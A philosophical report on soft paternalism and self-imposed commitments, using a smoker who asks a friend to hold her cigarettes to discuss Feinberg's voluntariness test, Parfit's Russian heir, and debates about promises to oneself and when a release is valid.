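# Soft paternalism and the release of self-imposed commitments: when to check whether a person abandoning a goal is choosing voluntarily

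## The unsafe bridge and Feinberg's test of voluntariness

Soft paternalism is the view, in moral and legal philosophy, that other people may interfere with a choice that mainly affects the chooser only if the choice is not voluntary enough, or briefly to find out whether it is. Philosophers developed it for people about to harm themselves, but it is also relevant to more everyday situations. Suppose a woman who wants to stop smoking gives her last packet to a friend and asks him not to give it back, whatever she says later. Ten days later, at the end of a bad evening, she asks him for a cigarette. He could hand it over, refuse, or first ask her a question, such as whether she has given up on quitting or whether she would mind waiting until morning.

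People make similar arrangements with doctors, casinos, phone apps and AI assistants. In this report, a commitment is a goal that a person has asked someone or something else to keep her to. The holder is whoever or whatever keeps her to it, and a release ends the commitment at her own request. A voluntariness check is anything the holder puts between the request and the release, such as a question, a delay or a task, to find out whether the request is voluntary. The friend with the cigarettes would also like to know whether the request is a lapse (a departure from a goal the person still has) or a change of mind (a considered revision of the goal).

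### Mill's bridge

The standard example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Someone starts across a bridge that others know to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill held that a public officer, or anyone else, may seize him and turn him back. He did not count this as a real loss of liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants and the walker "does not desire to fall into the river".

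Mill permits seizing the walker only when the harm is certain and there is no time to warn him. When there is only a danger of harm, Mill says, nobody but the walker can judge whether his reasons justify the risk, so others should warn him and then leave him alone, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. That exception fits the smoker better than the case of the unsafe bridge does, because she knows what cigarettes do to people and her friend has all evening to talk to her. If Mill gives him any ground for making her wait, it is that craving and a bad day have temporarily impaired her ability to reflect.

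In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, Gerald Dworkin imagines a walker who is about to cross a damaged bridge and speaks only Japanese, so the people on the bank cannot tell him about the damage. A soft paternalist would hold him back by force to find out whether he knows. If he does know and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, the soft paternalist must let him.

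In *Harm to Self*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg (1986) argued that bystanders may assume the walker is unaware of the danger, because people very rarely cross unsafe bridges on purpose and somewhat more often do so by mistake. They may therefore presume that his choice is nonvoluntary. This presumption is always open to rebuttal, but Feinberg did not want the person under restraint to carry the burden of rebutting it. Making a man prove that he is calm, competent and free would show little respect for his autonomy. Those who stopped him should investigate the facts, including his testimony.

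Smokers routinely ask for cigarettes on purpose, so general experience gives the smoker's friend no reason to presume that her request is involuntary. Unlike the bystanders at the bridge, he has evidence about her in particular, because he knows what she said ten days ago. But she may have revised her goals since then.

### Hard paternalism and two versions of the soft view

A hard paternalist will sometimes override even a voluntary, informed choice for the chooser's own good. Feinberg tests the difference between this view and liberalism with the case of Mr. Roe, a patient who asks his doctor for a drug. The doctor warns him that it will probably damage his health, but Roe replies that he expects enough pleasure from it to make the risk worthwhile. If he means this and has the facts right, a soft paternalist has no further ground for stopping him, but a hard paternalist may. Feinberg thought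 the soft view was so close to ordinary liberalism that he would have preferred to call it "soft anti-paternalism", and he kept the usual label only to avoid confusion.

Dworkin and Feinberg define the soft view differently. On Dworkin's narrower definition, interference is justified only where it is necessary to determine whether the person is acting voluntarily and with knowledge. Feinberg's also permits preventing harmful conduct that is substantially nonvoluntary. The difference matters after the check is complete. Feinberg describes a man who, drunk and badly informed, agrees one night to a dangerous proposal. Others may block the deal until he is sober and has the facts, but if he agrees again the next morning, they have no further grounds to stop him. Read strictly, the narrow definition would require them to stop interfering as soon as they established that he was drunk, which can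 hardly be what anyone intends. Both definitions allow the friend with the cigarettes to ask the question, but only Feinberg's allows the friend to say "not tonight" when the answer shows that she is in no state to decide.

Feinberg was writing about the criminal law, whereas here the person interfering is a friend. *Harm to Self* does say that soft paternalism makes some private interference legitimate. But Richard Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005), could not find Feinberg committed either way on whether a private person may act toward another for paternalistic reasons. Applying *Harm to Self* to friends, casinos and apps therefore extends the theory. Mistakes are less serious in these cases, since refusing someone a cigarette does less harm than imprisoning them. The holder's position is also unusual because the person he is obstructing gave it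 to him.

### The model of a perfectly voluntary choice

To say when a choice is voluntary enough, Feinberg first collected everything that lawyers and moralists ever count against voluntariness. The result is a model of a perfectly voluntary choice, with the possible defects in five groups:

1. The chooser is competent. He is not an infant, insane, comatose or severely impaired in intellect.
2. He does not choose under coercion or duress, whether it comes from a threat, a natural danger or a hard bargainer in a much stronger position.
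3. Nobody has steered him by subtler manipulation, such as subliminal or post-hypnotic suggestion.
4. He does not choose out of ignorance or false belief, either about the facts or about the likely consequences of his options.
5. His circumstances are not temporarily distorting. Impulse, fatigue, agitation, strong passion or mood, alcohol, pain, neurotic compulsion and severe time pressure all belong in this group.

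The smoker meets the first four conditions but fails the fifth in several ways, because she is tired, upset and in withdrawal. Almost anyone who asks for a cigarette while trying to quit is in the same state, so a friend who applied the model as it stands would almost never have to hand one over.

Feinberg rejected the model as a standard for much the same reason. Few people could name many choices of their own that met every item, and even a single item can give the wrong answer. Someone who takes an aspirin is in pain, but he still takes it voluntarily. If every false belief about consequences counted, all losing bets would be nonvoluntary. Judges at a boxing match decide in sixty seconds, but their decisions can still be voluntary. A person who angrily cuts off a favor to someone who has wronged him may still mean it.

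Feinberg also rejected two standards from Aristotle. Aristotle called an act voluntary if the agent was neither physically compelled nor ignorant of the circumstances. This standard counts the acts of small children, drunkards and people under a tyrant's threats as voluntary, so it is far too low for deciding when to interfere. Aristotle's stricter standard, "deliberate choice", requires time, information, a clear head and well-developed powers of reasoning. Feinberg had used it in a 1971 paper but came to think that was a mistake. So few acts meet this standard that others could nearly always interfere, and soft paternalism would differ little in practice from hard paternalism.

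Whether a choice counts as voluntary can also depend on the background one takes for granted. Feinberg's example is a prisoner nine years into a fifty-year sentence. The authorities offer to cut the term to ten years if he will spend twelve months as the subject of a dangerous medical experiment, and he accepts. Compared with a free man's choices, his consent looks coerced, because the alternative is decades in a place he hates. If his imprisonment is taken as given, he chose voluntarily, provided nobody lied to him, drugged him or threatened him. Feinberg held that the right background depends on the purpose of the inquiry. The smoker's craving raises the same problem. It distorts her choice if the background is a calm morning, but craving is also the ordinary condition of someone giving up nicotine. A standard that she can meet only once she has stopped wanting cigarettes is useless for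 judging a request to have one.

### The sliding threshold

Feinberg proposed a variable threshold for voluntariness, with rules of thumb for setting it. The riskier the conduct, the more voluntary it must be. Risk combines the gravity of the harm with its probability, so a 50 percent chance of serious injury calls for a stricter standard than a 20 percent chance. Irreversible harm also raises the threshold, because an onlooker who misjudges an irrevocable act cannot correct the error. The standard also varies with the setting and purpose, as it does in law, where pressure too slight to invalidate a confession might still invalidate a will.

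Two examples show how the threshold depends on the harm at stake. A man is about to put cherry jam on his toast, believing it is strawberry. His choice rests on a mistake, so it is defective under the fourth heading, but it will do him no harm and the threshold is very low. A companion might mention the mistake but should not forcibly stop him. Now suppose the man is about to sprinkle arsenic on his eggs. The defect may be exactly the same, a false belief about what is in the container, but the harm is death, which is close to certain and irreversible. The companion must therefore step in and find out whether he knows what he is doing. If he fully understands, Feinberg holds that further force is not warranted.

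In another pair of cases, the defect in voluntariness is the same but the danger differs. A very drunk man who is about to jump into a shallow, icy pond that he takes for a warm, deep pool deserves a warning. If the same man is about to jump into a stream deep enough to drown in, whoever sees him has a duty to question him carefully before letting him go on.

The threshold of voluntariness for the smoker depends on what she is asking for. One cigarette does very little harm. Ending her attempt to quit might mean decades of smoking and a serious risk of lung cancer or heart disease, though that harm is slow, uncertain and for a long while reversible, since she can try again next week. Feinberg noticed that the same behavior can be given thin or thick descriptions. A man's single act might be described as shaking a bottle, seasoning his eggs or poisoning himself. Feinberg wanted the description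 that includes the relevant consequences. With a commitment, it is often unclear which consequences those are, and a holder who always chooses the thickest description can set the threshold as high as he likes.

Mill and Feinberg disagreed about how much friction is acceptable, meaning the small amounts of time or effort that someone adds to an action without forbidding it. Mill accepted warning labels on poisons, because no buyer can want to remain ignorant of what he has bought. He objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because this would be expensive for people with legitimate uses and would sometimes prevent them from buying at all. He also thought that a tax imposed solely to make drink harder to obtain differed from prohibition only in degree. Feinberg would have allowed more. He wanted the state to confront smokers constantly with the medical facts, and he thought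 it might even be justified in making smoking more difficult or less attractive, as long as it did not ban it. Both would probably have accepted a check that consisted of a question taking ten seconds to answer.

### Is the sliding threshold hard paternalism in disguise?

Suppose two people are equally drunk and equally confused, and differ only in the size of the harm they risk. Onlookers stop the one who risks more and let the other proceed. The size of the harm then seems to determine whether they intervene, though voluntariness was supposed to determine it, and preventing harm regardless of the chooser's will is hard paternalism. If the degree of voluntariness required rises steeply enough with the harm, no real choice will ever be voluntary enough.

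Feinberg conceded that soft paternalists can appear to be minimizing harm, but replied that they aim to ensure nobody comes to harm, or risks it, without having really chosen to. This is also different from minimizing nonvoluntary behavior. The graver the harm, the more it matters to be right about whether the person chose it. In his view, the gravity and probability of the harm may raise the required degree of voluntariness, but an onlooker's opinion that the goal is not worth the risk may not, because that would bring the onlooker's values into a test of someone else's will. If there is a safer route to the same goal and the chooser doesn't know about it, the onlooker may tell him, since his ignorance makes the choice less voluntary. If he still prefers the dangerous route, he must be allowed to take it.

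The reply works as long as people can still meet the raised standard. Feinberg evidently meant this to be possible, since he was prepared to let even an informed heroin user go ahead. His case would have been stronger if he had relied more on his own distinction between how voluntary a choice must be and how strict the evidence for its voluntariness must be. We can require better evidence before an irreversible step without having any opinion about what the chooser ought to want, but requiring a more voluntary choice than people normally make comes much closer to what the critics suspect.

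Feinberg's test is weakest where he treats a choice as suspicious on its face. If Mr. Roe's drug gave an hour of mild euphoria followed by a violent and painful death, he wrote, the risk would be so unreasonable as to raise a strong presumption of irrationality. This lets the onlooker's sense of what is worthwhile back in as evidence. As a safeguard, Feinberg forbids circular reasoning. One may not argue that the choice is mad because nobody sane would make it, and then that it is nonvoluntary because it is mad. There must be independent evidence of illness, severe depression or some other impairment, and without it the restraint must end. A friend who is sure that quitting is right will find that rule hard to follow.

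Arneson's criticism goes beyond the threshold. He argues that soft paternalists have to defend their view against both hard anti-paternalists and hard paternalists. Hard anti-paternalists would leave any competent adult alone as long as nobody is coercing him, however impulsive or misinformed he is. Arneson points out that Feinberg's own comparison between personal and national sovereignty supports their view, because nobody thinks the United States may send troops into Mexico to stop its government from legislating on the basis of false theories. Against hard paternalists, Feinberg has to claim that interference is permissible when a choice falls just below the threshold but never when it falls just above. Arneson calls this position "personal sovereignty lite" and accuses its defenders of making a fetish of voluntary choice.

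Arneson's hardest case is Tom, the Pouting Young Adult. Tom has lost a job or a lover, or has seen someone else adopt the rabbit he wanted from an animal shelter, and he wants to die. He is not ill or deceived, and he knows that the disappointment would pass. Feinberg's principles give him a right to go ahead, and Arneson thinks that any theory that does so has gone radically wrong. He proposes instead a duty, owed partly to oneself, to make something worthwhile of one's life. William Edmundson's reply, *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"* (2005), grants that this duty fits common intuitions about such cases, but counts it as a drawback that the duty brings in an "ideal-regarding" notion of a person's interests. Russ Shafer-Landau, in *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2005), called Feinberg's case against paternalism the most thorough that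 any liberal philosopher had produced, and said that it had once convinced him but that he was now less sure.

Tom's case is a strong objection to an absolute right to do as one voluntarily chooses, but it is less relevant to whether a friend may ask a question before handing over a cigarette. Arneson also argues that people differ, through no fault of their own, in how well they choose, and that a rule against all hard paternalism favors good choosers, who would gain little from protection anyway. This point applies more directly to the friend, because someone who asks him to hold her cigarettes has already judged herself a bad chooser in this respect and arranged her own protection. If he releases her at the first request, on principle, he takes that protection away.

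### Weakness of will

The most serious difficulty for commitments comes from Feinberg's brief remark about weakness of will, or *akrasia*, which is acting in a way one knows at the time to be unreasonable. His example is lighting another cigarette. Often no compulsion, irresistible passion or even special temptation explains such an act, and it seems fully voluntary. Later, discussing motorcyclists who admit they should wear helmets but can't be bothered, he says that nobody is more voluntarily unreasonable than a person who admits to being weak-willed. He asks readers to recall how often they have done the convenient thing while knowing better, only out of laziness or habit.

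If he is right, the smoker can pass the test while doing precisely what she asked her friend to prevent. Voluntariness is one distinction, and the distinction between a lapse and a change of mind is another that cuts across it:

| | Voluntary enough | Not voluntary enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse | She still wants to quit, expects to regret the cigarette, and asks anyway | She still wants to quit, and asks while very drunk |
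| Change of mind | She has thought it over and would rather smoke | She has thought it over and stopped trying, in the false belief that quitting no longer helps after twenty years |

A voluntariness check sorts requests by column, and her friend wanted to sort them by row.

Feinberg's appeal to settled values does not close the gap. He suggests that in most contexts voluntariness depends mainly on whether a choice faithfully expresses the person's settled values. A lapse should fail this test, since it goes against a value she still holds. But Feinberg allowed exceptions, such as the person who voluntarily acts out of character for some purpose of the moment, and his treatment of weak will shows that he did not use the test to rule out lapses. Arneson criticizes the test on similar grounds, because people sometimes voluntarily choose to act against their settled values.

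In Feinberg's descriptions, regret distinguishes a lapse from a voluntary choice. The weak-willed person regrets his failings and knows their source. The romantic gambler, who prefers a short and exciting life to a careful one, has no regrets even when he loses, and Feinberg insists that his preference is authentic. But the holder has to decide before any regret appears, and predicting it doesn't settle the matter. Arneson points out that if young adults voluntarily take up smoking, knowing that older people tend to wish they had not, a soft paternalist has no case for stopping them. The friend can instead ask her whether she still wants to be a non-smoker now.

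Nir Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, proposes extending soft paternalism to choices that fall short of a person's own "true" or "ideal" self, even when she is competent and informed. His main case is Mr. R., a forty-two-year-old left paralyzed and dependent on a ventilator by a riding accident. A few days after the accident, he asks the staff to disconnect it. Two years earlier, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. Ben-Moshe treats the earlier statement as evidence of what Mr. R. really values, and so as a reason to hesitate. But every change of mind departs from what the person said before, so this kind of evidence counts against both the sincere convert and the backslider. Ben-Moshe's remedy is conversation. If Mr. R. has talked his situation through over an extended period and still prefers to die, his doctors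 should accept that this may be what he really wants. The remedy is sound, but it takes time and depends heavily on the holder being honest about when the conversation has gone on long enough.

Dworkin's entry distinguishes weak from strong paternalism, and this distinction fits the smoker better than the one between hard and soft. A weak paternalist interferes only with means that would defeat the person's own ends, for example by making someone who prefers safety to convenience wear a seat belt, while a strong paternalist will interfere with the ends themselves. Refusing a cigarette to a woman who still wants to quit is weak paternalism, and refusing it after she has abandoned the goal is strong. But overriding a competent woman's voluntary lapse is hard paternalism even when it is weak, and Feinberg would not allow it without further justification.

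Feinberg held that coercing a weak-willed person into behaving more sensibly would infringe his autonomy, but that he may use that same autonomy to invite the coercion in advance, if others agree to cooperate, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast. The friend's right to refuse the smoker would then rest on her earlier request, and he would not need to find anything wrong with her present one. But she is now asking him to give up the authority she gave him. Feinberg treats separately the question of how much an earlier self may impose on a later one. Mill's discussion of slavery contracts suggests a limit, since he denied that a person could be "free not to be free", while Arneson reads Feinberg's idea of sovereignty as letting a past voluntary choice rightfully bind the chooser in the present.

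## The Russian heir and the promise to oneself: who can release an earlier commitment

The smoker has made two requests of her friend, ten days apart, and he cannot grant both. Feinberg discusses such conflicts in a part of *Harm to Self* about deciding for one's future self. He suggests first asking which request is closer to being genuinely voluntary, or better reflects the person's settled disposition over time. The ordinary test of soft paternalism concerns only the choice a person is making now, but the friend also needs to know how voluntary the earlier request was, because that request gave him his authority to refuse the later one.

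### Comparing the two requests

Some cases are easy because the later request is clearly defective. A man asks a friend to wake him at five in the morning and to ignore his protests. When he mumbles at five that he has changed his mind, the friend should still wake him, because he gave the original instruction with a clear head. Another man, who has a drinking problem, asks the host of next week's party to pour him no more than two drinks, whatever he says at the time. If he takes this back in the excitement of the party, the host should still follow the earlier request.

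Feinberg treats Odysseus in much the same way. Circe had warned him that the Sirens' singing enchants everyone who hears it and leads them to their deaths. He wanted to hear it anyway, so he told his sailors to plug their ears, tie him to the mast and keep him there until the ship was out of danger, even if he ordered them to let him go. When he heard the singing, he ordered them to release him, and they kept him tied. Feinberg groups his plea with choices that result from coercion or fraud, and thinks the sailors were right to infer that the real Odysseus was the one who gave the first order.

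The comparison can also favor the later request. Someone who is enraged, or in a deep but temporary depression after a shock, might make a friend promise to do something and to treat the promise as irrevocable. Later he calms down, thinks it over and asks the friend to disregard the promise. Feinberg holds that the friend who agrees does not violate the man's autonomy. People make many resolutions in disgust or panic, so a holder has reason to consider the person's state of mind when she made the commitment as carefully as her state of mind when she wants to end it.

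The smoker's case is harder than any of these. She is tired and craving a cigarette, but she is awake and can discuss the matter sensibly, and on Feinberg's account of weak will she may be asking quite voluntarily. If she was also calm when she handed over the packet, the two choices may be about equally voluntary.

### When both requests are voluntary

In the even case, Feinberg thinks the earlier request governs, provided that the person acted fully voluntarily when she gave up the right to revoke it or told the holder to disregard later instructions. He regards "earlier self" and "later self" as figures of speech for one person at different times, and thinks she may dispose of her own future. If the law or her friends prevented her from trading future liberties for present benefits, she might have more liberties over her whole life, but she would have less say in how to distribute them.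 He mentions a woman who sells her business and agrees not to open a competing one in the same city. A buyer would pay little for that agreement if she could withdraw a year later.

The proviso excludes many everyday commitments, because people often understand them from the start as tentative. The smoker told her friend not to give the packet back "whatever she says later", which sounds like a waiver of her right to be released, though she may only have been emphatic. If she did waive the right, the friend can refuse her without finding any fault in her present request. Otherwise, a sufficiently voluntary request ends the arrangement.

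Derek Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) contains the best-known example of a deliberate waiver. A young nineteenth-century Russian expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise not to consent if he ever changes his mind and asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. By middle age he has lost them, and he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

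Feinberg thinks the wife's promise still binds her. Her husband, whom Feinberg calls Boris, knew the risks when he gave up the right to release her. Boris has since changed in exactly the way he feared, and Feinberg argues that this change cannot be a reason to cancel the arrangement, because it was the whole reason for making it.

That argument depends on what the person was guarding against. Boris was explicitly guarding against a change of mind, while the smoker was probably thinking of lapses on bad evenings. If she reflected for a month and then said she would rather be a smoker, she would not be doing what she had asked her friend to prevent. So even someone who accepts Feinberg's strict view has a reason to check whether a request reflects a lapse or a change of mind, since the earlier instruction may cover only lapses.

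Feinberg concedes that if the wife's refusal would plunge Boris into permanent and severe misery, she might be right to relent out of pity or humanity. He insists that she would still be breaking a real obligation, and that she should admit this rather than persuade herself that the obligation has disappeared. Not every hardship would justify breaking the promise, and a miserable night without nicotine would not be enough.

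According to Parfit, most people disagree with Feinberg and believe that a person of sound mind can always release someone from a promise made to him, whatever the promise was. On this view, writing "never release me" into a promise cannot make it unwaivable. Parfit illustrates the exception for people who are not of sound mind with a case almost identical to the smoker's. He asks someone to promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs for them. He agrees that his begging would not release the other person, but only because addiction clouds judgment.

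Feinberg and the common view therefore disagree about whether a person can give up the power of release itself. If she can, the holder mainly has to establish what she agreed to at the start, whereas if she cannot, the holder has to check whether she is choosing voluntarily when she asks to be released. For ordinary commitments, the common view is safer to assume. Few people who give a friend their cigarettes have considered whether they want to lose the power to ask for them back, and Feinberg's argument applies only to people who gave up that power knowingly.

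### Is it still the same person?

One could resist Feinberg's verdict by denying that the Boris who asks for release is the person who made the arrangement. Parfit's theory of personal identity makes this conceivable. On what he calls the Complex View, a person's survival over time consists only in bodily and psychological continuity. Psychological continuity is made up of direct connections, such as remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. These connections can be many or few, and after a marked change of character or conviction they may be weak enough for someone to speak of "an earlier self", much as historians speak of medieval England as if it were a different country.

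Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from this. The middle-aged Boris could object that he never agreed to anything, and that the wishes of a man who no longer exists should not govern him. But Parfit used the example to explain why the wife might feel that she could not be released. She made her promise to the young man she married. If he no longer exists, nobody can release her, just as nobody can release us from a promise to a dead man to help his children. Parfit needs the change of self for this result because he assumes the common view that a husband of sound mind could otherwise have released her.

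Feinberg agrees with Parfit that the wife remains bound, and points out that wills and insurance policies also outlast the people who made them. But he denies that a person who changes becomes a different person. His main target is Donald Regan, who had suggested that restraining a smoker protects someone else, the later self who has lung cancer and has renounced smoking. Regan said the same of a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet and becomes prudent after an accident. Feinberg answers that the injured cyclist keeps her name, her marriage, her debts and her police record, and has merely learned to be careful. Restraining her for her own later good is paternalism, and he thinks it more honest to call it that. He adds that even a murderer who reforms on death row remains the same person, because he cannot repent of a crime unless he regards it as his own. Regan revised his essay as *Paternalism,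 Freedom, Identity, and Commitment* (1983) and said that he reached no general conclusions in which he had much confidence.

*Parfit and the Russians* (Simon Beck, 1989) argues that Parfit uses the example inconsistently. Parfit thinks it plausible that one self cannot bind another by its promises. But then the young socialist had no right to sign away estates that only his later self would inherit, and the question of revoking the document should never have come up. Beck adds that if Boris has become a new self over twenty years, his wife probably has too, and her new self did not make the promise. Or perhaps neither change is complete. Boris has lost his socialism but presumably kept many of his memories and other traits, so he should keep some of his entitlement to release her. Beck says we can only guess how her remaining obligation and his remaining entitlement balance out.

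Courts have mostly avoided these puzzles. Matsumura, in *Binding Future Selves*, observes that they traditionally treat someone who entered an agreement as the same person at enforcement, even after a change of mind. They have made exceptions for certain agreements between intimates, on the ground that enforcement would improperly constrain the person's will. The argument from identity does little to settle the smoker's case either way. Ten days and a craving have not changed her basic values, and a holder who says that the "real" her has temporarily gone away is only describing impaired judgment.

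### Singer's argument against promises to oneself

Suppose now that the smoker has no friend to help her and simply promises herself that she will quit. She is both the person who made the promise and the person to whom she made it. In 1959 the philosopher Marcus Singer argued that nobody can owe anything to herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* entry sets out his three premises, which apply to her promise as follows:

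1. If one person has a duty to another, the other has a right against her.
2. Anyone who has a right can give it up, and so release the person who has the duty.
3. If the smoker owed it to herself not to smoke, she would therefore have a right against herself, and could release herself whenever she liked.
4. But nobody can release herself from an obligation.
5. So she does not owe it to herself, and her promise does not bind her.

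Steps 1, 2 and 4 are Singer's premises, and the others follow once both parties are the same person. Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that a sovereign who can repeal the laws is not subject to them, since "he is free, that can be free when he will". Kant also noticed the apparent contradiction, but he defended duties to oneself. Singer concluded that people who say they have promised themselves something are only expressing a firm resolve.

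The difficulty remains when the friend is involved. He owes his promise to the smoker, so if she can release him from it at will, he restrains her no more than her own resolve does. Whatever gives a promise to oneself some force will also help explain what he is entitled to hold her to.

### Duties that nobody can waive

The most popular reply to Singer is that people cannot waive their duties to themselves. Kantians distinguish duties that others can enforce, such as paying a debt, from duties to care about people and respect them for the right reasons. A creditor can cancel a debt, but our neighbors cannot cancel our duty to respect them, and perhaps we cannot cancel our duty to respect ourselves. Daniel Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, objects that duties of this kind are more like moral advice, since nobody may demand or compel compliance. They also don't explain how the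 smoker's promise could bind her, because if she has such a duty to look after her health, she had it before she promised. Muñoz notes that Margaret Paton and Alison Hills, who defend duties to oneself along these lines, accept that people cannot make binding promises to themselves.

Muñoz allows that some duties might be too important to waive, at least for trivial reasons. Torturing a person for someone else's amusement wrongs them even if they consent, whereas a flick on the arm doesn't. He admits he has no theory of which duties these are. A resolution to stop smoking probably doesn't create one, since most people think an adult may reconsider it.

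Agnès Baehni (2023), in *Review of Schofield (2021)*, explains Paul Schofield's reply with the example of a smoker she calls Alan. Alan enjoys smoking and has no symptoms yet, but in twenty years he will have interests that his smoking damages. From that later perspective, he could legitimately demand that he stop now. Only from that perspective could he waive the demand, and he cannot occupy it yet, so the duty he owes himself still binds him. Schofield treats Alan as one person who occupies different perspectives at different times.

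This makes ordinary sacrifices hard to justify. Yuliya Kanygina (2021), in *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence*, imagines an operation that will cause 100 units of pain now and prevent 600 units of chronic pain later. If the patient's future contains ten perspectives, each stands to suffer only 60 units. Schofield wants us to take the separateness of perspectives seriously, so we may not add their complaints together. We have to compare them one at a time with the complaint of the present perspective, which faces 100 units and so has the strongest objection. Having the operation then looks like generosity toward one's later selves, although it is just good sense. Schofield answers that he has not said how demanding the duties are. Janis Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, replies that Schofield would have to make them much weaker than our duties to other people, and would then have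 to explain the difference, since he models our relation to our later selves on our relation to others.

Schofield's theory also does not explain what a resolution adds, which is what interests a holder most. Alan has his duty whether or not he ever resolved to quit. And if only the Alan of twenty years from now can release him, the release will come too late to be of any use to him.

### Bound until released

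Other philosophers deny step 4 of the argument and hold that people can release themselves. In *The Importance of Self-Promises*, Connie Rosati (2011) denies that this makes promises to oneself impossible. When one person makes a promise to another, the promisee's power to cancel it does not show that the promisor is already free. The same should be true when one person fills both roles, so she is bound until she releases herself.

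Muñoz tests the point with deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. He translates Hobbes's slogan into the formula ◊◊p → ◊p, where the diamond means "it is permissible that". In words, if it is permissible to make something permissible, then it is permissible already. He then gives a counterexample. Imagine a state that forbids birthday cakes but grants an exemption to anyone who petitions for one. Let *p* be "he bakes a cake", and consider three possible situations:

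- In *w₁* he has not petitioned and does not bake.
- In *w₂* he has petitioned and does not bake.
- In *w₃* he has petitioned and bakes.

The law in *w₁* permits him to petition for an exemption, and so permits *w₂*, where he has one. The law in *w₂* permits *w₃*. But the law in *w₁* does not permit *w₃*, because he may not bake without an exemption. So in *w₁*, ◊◊p is true and ◊p is false, which means that someone can be allowed to release himself from an obligation while still being bound by it.

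This shows that self-release is coherent, but a promise one can cancel at any moment might still be useless. Schofield compares a person under such a duty to a detainee who has the keys to her own handcuffs. Muñoz largely accepts this objection. He thinks a reason against doing something must keep its force even if the person decides to do it. If the smoker's decision to light a cigarette counts as her consent, her duty disappears as soon as she decides, so it never gave her a reason to refrain. He compares this to promising someone a ride from the airport when you know she will cheerfully let you off if you call. In his view, you have a duty to drive there, but the duty gives you no reason to go, because you could just as well call.

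Schaab disagrees about the airport. In his view, the driver's duty ends only if he calls first, so a driver who stays at home without calling has done wrong. Schaab also argues that a duty must give reasons, because otherwise nobody could sensibly blame a person for violating it. His example is Francis, who finishes his best painting, hears his contemptuous brother ridicule it, and destroys it to win the brother's approval. Francis later blames himself, but he would have nothing to blame himself for if destroying the painting had also released him from his duty to himself.

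If deciding to smoke were enough to release the smoker from her promise, she could never break it, since every violation would cancel it first, and a lapse would be the same as a change of mind. Rosati identifies the real difficulty for promises to oneself as finding a plausible distinction between release and breach. Tim Oakley's proposal has trouble here too. He thinks that we have a moral right to direct our own lives, and that we can sometimes change what we ought to do on balance by settling on a course of action. That may be so, but a person giving in to a craving has also settled on a course of action. Muñoz himself suggests something better in passing, when he says that people can release themselves if they take the choice seriously and have fairly good reasons.

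Schaab makes release harder by tying the duty to one of a person's roles. If he owes it to himself, as a philosopher, to work on a paper, then only considerations that matter to him as a philosopher can release him, and a wish to play video games does not. This explains why a craving does not release the smoker from a duty she has as someone trying to quit. It also allows some good reasons to release a person, as in Schaab's example of a man who promised himself to save for a laptop and then received a raise that let him buy it immediately. It is less clear how this would work for someone who no longer cares about the goal at all. A woman who has stopped wanting to be a non-smoker has no reason to consider what mattered to her when she was trying to quit.

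### A release has to be autonomous

Kanygina distinguishes release from breach by asking why a release works. When I release you from a promise, I change what you may do by saying so. Kanygina argues that this power is the same as, or very close to, the power of consent, and depends on the same conditions. A drunk or confused person who told you that you could forget your promise would not have released you.

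Kanygina concludes that the power to release someone from a promise comes from the value of autonomy, our ability to reflect on our motives and endorse or reject them. It cannot come from the benefit to the person who uses it, since I can release you from a promise even if this leaves me worse off. If the power comes from the value of autonomy, a release that a person does not make autonomously lacks what would have given it force. A release is autonomous only if the person is competent, has a sufficient range of options, and endorses what she is doing on reflection.

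Two people who inject themselves with the same experimental drug illustrate the difference. Bob, a medical student, does it in a fit of bravado to impress senior colleagues, although he knows the risks and knows his colleagues will think him reckless. Saloni, who leads the project, is one test away from a possible breakthrough. She cannot bear to wait for a volunteer and accepts the danger for something she cares about. Kanygina says that if we have a duty to ourselves not to cause ourselves pointless harm, Saloni released herself from it and Bob violated it. Linda, a diabetic who craves cake, tells herself that a piece or two can do no harm, although she knows the risk. She feels guilty afterward, and Kanygina thinks the guilt is appropriate.

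This makes self-release subject to a voluntariness condition stricter than Feinberg's. Weak-willed acts can pass Feinberg's test, but Kanygina does not count them as autonomous. A smoker who still wants to quit therefore does not release herself by giving in, though she does release herself if she has thought it over and would rather smoke. A check based on this condition would be much better at distinguishing lapses from changes of mind.

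But if weak-willed release is invalid because release is a form of consent, then weak-willed consent ought to be invalid too. Kanygina recognizes that this seems to imply that a weak-willed adulterer does not consent to sex, and replies that consent may come in degrees and that the parallel between consenting to others and releasing oneself has limits. This reply is reasonable, but it means that the friend cannot simply apply the condition to every request he receives. A guest on a diet who asks for a second helping against her better judgment has still given her host permission to serve it.

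The condition is also hard to apply. Kanygina suggests that people usually have privileged access to their own states of mind, and that later guilt is a sign that they knew they had no good reason. But a smoker who is alone has to decide whether she endorses smoking while a craving affects her judgment, and she may be very good at finding reasons. A question from someone else could help her.

The holder's difficulty is knowing another person's mind. Kanygina distinguishes whether a person has consented from whether someone else may act as if she had, and argues that higher stakes require better evidence. In the example, a patient asks for yet another cosmetic operation. She says she wants to look more attractive, but really wants to feel differently about herself. A surgeon who has asked sensible questions may believe that she consents, and may still be at fault for operating without first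 sending her to a psychologist. This is close to Feinberg's sliding threshold, but Kanygina raises the standard of evidence without changing the required state of mind. The argument applies only if the other person is permitted to do nothing. A surgeon may decline to operate, but it is less clear that a friend may keep a packet of cigarettes that belongs to someone else. If he has no right to keep it, mistakenly refusing to return it wrongs its owner, just as mistakenly returning it might.

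### Is a check she asked for paternalism?

Suppose that when the smoker gave her friend the packet, she also said, "If I ask for it, first ask me whether I've given up on quitting." Ten days later he asks the question, and she is annoyed. It sounds odd to call him a paternalist for doing what she told him to do.

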